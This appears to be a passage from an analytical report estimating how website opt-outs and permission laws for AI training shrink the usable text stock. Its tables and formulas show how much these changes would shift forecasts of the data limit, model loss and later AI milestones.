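Suppose training sets grow by a factor of g each year. A training set of D tokens reaches a stock of S tokens after t years, when D × gᵗ = S, so t = ln(S/D) / ln(g). Refusals shrink the stock to S × (1 − r × h), where r is the restricted share and h is the rate at which developers honour refusals. With the smaller stock in the formula, the date moves by

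Shift in years = ln(1 − r × h) / ln(g)

A negative result means the limit comes sooner. If r is 28%, h is 1 and g is 2.5, the shift is ln(0.72) / ln(2.5) = −0.329 / 0.916 = −0.36 years, or about four months sooner.

The table uses three growth rates. The slow rate is DeepSeek's, based on its increase from 15 trillion tokens in December 2024 to the 33 trillion that *DeepSeek-V4* reports for June 2026. The middle rate is between Villalobos and colleagues' 2.4-fold growth and the 2.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. The fast rate is the long-run rate for language models in Epoch AI's database.

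| Share of the stock lost (r × h) | g = 1.7 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 28% | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 45% | 14 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60% | 21 months | 1 year | 8 months |
| 95% | 5.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| *For comparison: a stock ten times smaller* | *4.3 years* | *2.5 years* | *1.8 years* |

At the middle growth rate, each halving of the stock brings the limit nine months closer, so even a 95% loss moves it by only a little over three years. Slower growth lengthens both the shift and the wait by the same proportion. Starting from 36 trillion tokens, the largest text training set that a developer has clearly disclosed, a 28% loss therefore shortens the wait for a 300-trillion-token limit by 15% at any growth rate.

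Most of these shifts are small compared with the effect of the tenfold uncertainty in the stock itself, shown in the last row. Developers' own choices can also move the date more than opt-outs do. Fivefold overtraining, for example, moves it as far as losing 55% of the stock would.

The 28% and 45% in the table come from Longpre and colleagues, but neither is a share of the stock. The 28% covers only C4's biggest sources (the figure for all of C4 is about 5%), and the 45% counts restrictions in terms of service. C4 is also an English collection from 2019, while the stock includes every language. A forecaster who puts 28% into the formula is applying the rate for the most restricted part of the web to all of it.

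### What would the missing text cost in accuracy?

The Chinchilla law gives a second measure of the damage, the rise in a model's loss. The table applies the law to a fixed model size and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3 and *Apertus*. Besiroglu and colleagues give two sets of constants for the law, one from their own corrected fit and the other from the original team's fit, whose unrounded values they found in comments in the original paper's source file.

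| Text removed | Rise in loss, corrected fit | Rise in loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| 28% | 0.0040 | 0.0071 |

The corrected fit is the better guide. In that fit, the part of the loss due to limited text is 2085.43/D^0.3658, or 0.0316 at 15 trillion tokens. Removing 28% of the text raises this part of the loss by about 13%, a percentage that depends only on the exponent, which has a standard error of just 0.02. The 0.0316 figure is less certain because it extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the law.

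We can convert these losses into time by comparing them with the gains from more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. By the corrected law, a year of this growth would lower the loss of a model with 750 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, by 0.017. Removing 8% of the text therefore cancels less than three weeks of compute growth, and removing 28% cancels about two and a half months.

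A developer could avoid nearly all of this by training a larger model. Using 28% less text would free enough compute to train a model with 39% more parameters. The loss would then rise by only 0.0002, because at around 20 tokens per parameter, adding parameters almost fully makes up for the missing text. However, the larger model would need about 39% more compute for every token it generates, so running costs would rise even though test scores might hardly change.

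These figures are for losing a random part of the text, not the particular pages that owners have closed.

### From an earlier limit to a later milestone

Most forecasts are about when AI will reach milestones, such as being able to replace human researchers, not when text will run out. To connect the two, suppose a fraction s of yearly progress comes from new text. Once training sets reach the limit, progress continues at 1 − s times its former speed, so a milestone that would have come T years after the limit comes T/(1 − s) years after it instead. For a milestone two years after the limit, s = 0.1 adds nearly three months and s = 0.3 adds about ten.

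Opt-outs cause only a small part of that delay, because the stock is finite whether or not anyone refuses. They make the slower period start earlier. If it starts x years earlier, developers lose x × s years of full-speed progress and have to make it up at the slower speed:

Delay from opt-outs = x × s / (1 − s)

A 28% loss of text brings the limit forward by about four months. It would therefore delay a milestone that comes after the limit by two weeks if s is 0.1 and by less than two months if s is 0.3. Milestones that come before the limit aren't delayed.

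Nobody has measured s, but it can be estimated roughly. In the previous section's rough split, pretraining accounts for 6 of the 14 points that the Epoch index gains each year, or 43%. By the Chinchilla law, extra text accounts for about half of the improvement from scaling up, so s is about 0.2. That estimate is too high if better algorithms produced many of the 6 points, and too low if the gains from reasoning also depended on better pretrained models. A range of 0.1 to 0.3 allows for some of both.

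The formula also assumes that progress slows smoothly. A sudden stall would delay the dates more. Villalobos and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate.

### Three regimes compared

The table applies both formulas to three sets of rules, with g = 2.5. The delays are for milestones that would come after the limit, and each range runs from s = 0.1 to s = 0.3.

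| Regime | Stock lost | Limit comes sooner by | Later milestones slip by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's opt-outs, old copies kept | 1.8% | 1 week | 1–3 days |
| Today's opt-outs, every refused page removed | 12% | 7 weeks | 1–3 weeks |
| Refusal by default, old copies kept | 8% | 1 month | 4 days–2 weeks |
| Refusal by default, every refused page removed | 40% | 7 months | 3 weeks–3 months |
| Permission first, for new pages only | Up to 17% | Up to 2.5 months | Up to 1–5 weeks |
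| Permission first, for old copies too | 95% | 2.3 years (it applies at once) | 6–15 months |

If training sets grew 2.5-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens today, they would reach 300 trillion in spring 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. On those numbers, that milestone would come before text ran short under either today's opt-outs or refusal by default, so a shortage would not delay it. Closed developers may be much nearer the limit than the disclosed figures suggest, so their delays could begin sooner.

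### If developers honour today's opt-outs

The two rows for today's opt-outs use the 12% restricted share estimated earlier for English text. In the first row, developers treat old copies as they probably do now and lose 15% of the refused text. In the second, they remove all of the refused text, including old copies. The restricted share across all languages may be only half as large, in which case removing all the refused text would bring the limit forward by three and a half weeks instead of seven.

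Developers could replace the lost tokens by repeating a little of their data or slightly loosening their quality filters. Villalobos and colleagues are 95% confident that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. A developer that had been keeping the best 20% could make up for a 12% loss of text by keeping the best 23%. The extra pages would be a little worse on average, but using them would do almost no harm.

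Wider opt-outs would mainly hurt developers without archives from before 2023 and people who ask about subjects that the closed sites cover best. In medicine, buying access to a few publishers' work would probably help more than training on the same web text again, however many times it is repeated.

### If platforms refuse by default

The shared signal of October 2026 has no effect until somebody adds it to a site's robots.txt file. In Lawenda's count, at most 2.1% of a platform's sites carried a refusal when owners had to switch it on, compared with 60–95% when the platform set it by default. The signal's effect on the stock therefore depends mainly on whether the few companies that host other people's websites make it the default.

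How much text could they close? By the rough estimates of Longpre and colleagues, shops and blogs supply about 43% of C4's tokens, although some sites may count as both. Suppose that platforms hosting 40% of all tokens turned the signal on, that 12% of this text was already closed, and that the default stuck for four-fifths of the rest:

r = 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.40

If 60% kept the default instead, r would be 33% and the limit would come five months sooner. At 95%, r would be 45% and the limit would come eight months sooner. These figures assume that developers also delete the copies they already have. If they kept those copies, h would be 19% and the loss only 8%, based on the third section's central inputs adjusted for a signal that applies to every developer.

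Even the larger shift probably overstates the harm, because much of the closed text would be product descriptions, and developers would replace most of it with repeated and rewritten pages. Buying permission might also become easier, because a platform that sets the opt-out signal for a million small sites could offer one contract for all of them if its customer terms allowed it. But site owners often don't hold the rights to the content they publish, as Lawenda notes, so neither they nor their platform could license all of it.

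Smaller languages would lose the most. Lawenda warns that a few companies' defaults affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains for training. If a shop opts out, a developer of English models can find many others selling the same products, but a developer of Slovak models has far fewer pages to fall back on and may have to rely on translations.

Researchers could also lose access to web data, depending on which opt-out method the platforms choose. The shared signal doesn't block crawling, but the robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages for its customers blocks Common Crawl. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, 46 of the 47 opted-out sites with that file were missing from the Common Crawl list. Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them unrelated to commercial AI.

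### If the law requires permission first

Under an opt-in law, owners who didn't respond would be treated as having refused. If owners gave permission for 5% of a stock of 300 trillion tokens, 15 trillion would remain. That is as many as Meta used for Llama 3 in April 2024 and less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3 a year later. Even at the top of the stock estimate, only 50 trillion would remain.

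In this case, the limit would apply from the day the law took effect. The delay would have two parts:

1. The slower period would begin now instead of in spring 2029, about 2.3 years early. By the formula above, that delays later milestones by 3 months if s is 0.1 and by 12 months if s is 0.3.
2. The next model would train on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, which raises its loss by about 0.009. Eight months of growth in compute would make up for that. If pretraining supplies 6 of every 14 points of progress, this is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress overall.

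Together they add up to a delay of roughly 6 to 15 months. Milestones expected before 2029 would also come later, but by less, because the effects of the slowdown would have had less time to accumulate.

A law that covered only pages published from now on would move the dates far less. Villalobos and colleagues think indexed web text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. At 10%, two years of new pages would make up 17% of the stock, and losing all of them would bring the limit forward by two and a half months. That assumes the developer already has copies of all older pages, which may be true of a search company but not of a newcomer.

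Under a law requiring permission, the share of owners who give it would depend on defaults as much as the share who refuse does now. If owners had to switch permission on themselves, perhaps 2% would, and the stock would shrink by more than 95%. If platforms could switch it on for them, most pages on those platforms might stay open despite the law. A forecast could therefore depend more on who may consent, and how, than on whether the law passes.

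Repeating data would add little, because the 300-trillion-token estimate already counts several passes. Synthetic data would help more. The *K2-Horizon* developers showed that it can be made in large quantities, but rewriting other people's pages would still require permission.

Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers would get better value by paying specialists to write about the subjects with the least remaining text.

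The largest AI companies could afford to license a lot of text, but universities and small companies could not. A law in one country would move the dates only if it covered every model sold there, because developers could otherwise train their models in another country.

### Would substitutes absorb the loss?

Longpre and colleagues argue that restrictions, where developers respect them, are "rapidly biasing the diversity, freshness, and scaling laws" of AI systems. The near-zero gap that Fan and colleagues measured supports the opposite view, that the remaining pages and other substitutes make up for the loss. Both views are partly right, but on different points.

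The evidence suggests that substitutes can supply more data than opt-outs remove. Longpre and colleagues projected that robots.txt would restrict another 2–4% of tokens in a year. Each year of growth at that pace would bring the data limit forward by one to three weeks, even if developers removed every refused page. Their prediction that restrictions would "severely hamper" the growth of training data would come true only under something close to a law requiring developers to get permission.

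Their case on diversity is stronger, particularly for politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral news outlets block GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of content from hyperpartisan sources rose by 29% on the right and 19% on the left, in relative terms. Two releases aren't enough to show that blocking caused the change, since publishing also changed over those years. Still, repetition and rewriting wouldn't correct this skew, because they preserve the political balance of the remaining text. A developer would have to notice the skew and give the remaining moderate sources more weight.

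Diversity matters less, though, if users rarely need what is missing. Longpre and colleagues compared the biggest suppliers of C4 with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. News sites accounted for nearly 40% of those suppliers' tokens, but fewer than 1% of the requests seemed to be about news. More than 30% were for creative writing. The conversations came from a free service on a technical website in 2023 and 2024, so they may not resemble what people ask today. News articles can also help a model answer questions that aren't about news.

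The warning is strongest for recent information, because repeating old data or generating synthetic data doesn't supply new facts, and live search only partly makes up for the loss. The pages that stay open also need more cleaning. *DeepSeek-V4* describes filtering out mass-produced, automatically generated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse.

Opt-outs at today's level should have a much larger effect on forecasts of what models will know than on forecasts of when they will reach a general level of ability.

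### What should change a forecast?

A few observations would justify new numbers.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A broad token count puts the restricted share at 20% | The limit comes three months sooner if developers remove all of that text |
| A large international host of blogs or shops refuses training by default | Raise r at once, without waiting for the next audit |
| A court or regulator orders developers to delete old copies | Raise h from about 15% to 70%; with r at 12%, the limit comes five weeks sooner instead of one |
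| A major market adopts a permission law that covers old copies | Add 6–15 months to milestones after 2029, and less to earlier ones |
| A frontier developer discloses a training set of 100 trillion tokens | The limit is about 14 months away at 2.5-fold growth |
| The largest disclosed training sets stay near 36 trillion tokens for another year | The limit moves back by a year |

The last two deserve the most attention. One more year without growth would delay the limit by about seven times as much as full compliance with today's opt-outs would bring it forward. There are signs that a lack of text isn't holding developers back. For example, the largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, although its developers had used 22 trillion for several smaller ones.

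Site lists from Common Crawl miss many opt-outs, so Lawenda recommends counting them in random samples from domain registries. Estimating r still requires token counts from text that crawlers collected before the opt-outs began.

Test scores can also hide the damage. DeepSeek trained its smaller V4-Flash model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Before further training, Flash scored 88.7 and Pro 90.1 on MMLU, a broad academic exam. On *SimpleQA Verified*, which tests rare facts, Flash scored 30.1 and Pro 55.2. The larger model recalled many more rare facts from almost the same amount of text, so it could also lose more if the pages containing those facts were missing, and an exam like MMLU would barely show the loss.

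Even on SimpleQA Verified, a model could lose all knowledge of what publishers with opt-outs had printed and keep its score, because the test's creators removed the 809 questions that relied on those publishers' pages. The removed questions would be a better test of the effect of opt-outs. If new models improved more slowly on them than on the 1,855 questions that remained at that stage, restricted access to the pages would be a likely cause, provided the two sets were equally difficult to begin with.

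A test of recent knowledge would be even more informative. Researchers could write questions about events that particular sites covered before and after they blocked AI crawlers, along with similar questions drawn from sites that stayed open. They could then compare a model's scores on the two sets with live search switched off. A gap that appeared only for events after the blocks, and widened with each new model, would be good evidence that opt-outs were limiting what frontier models know.
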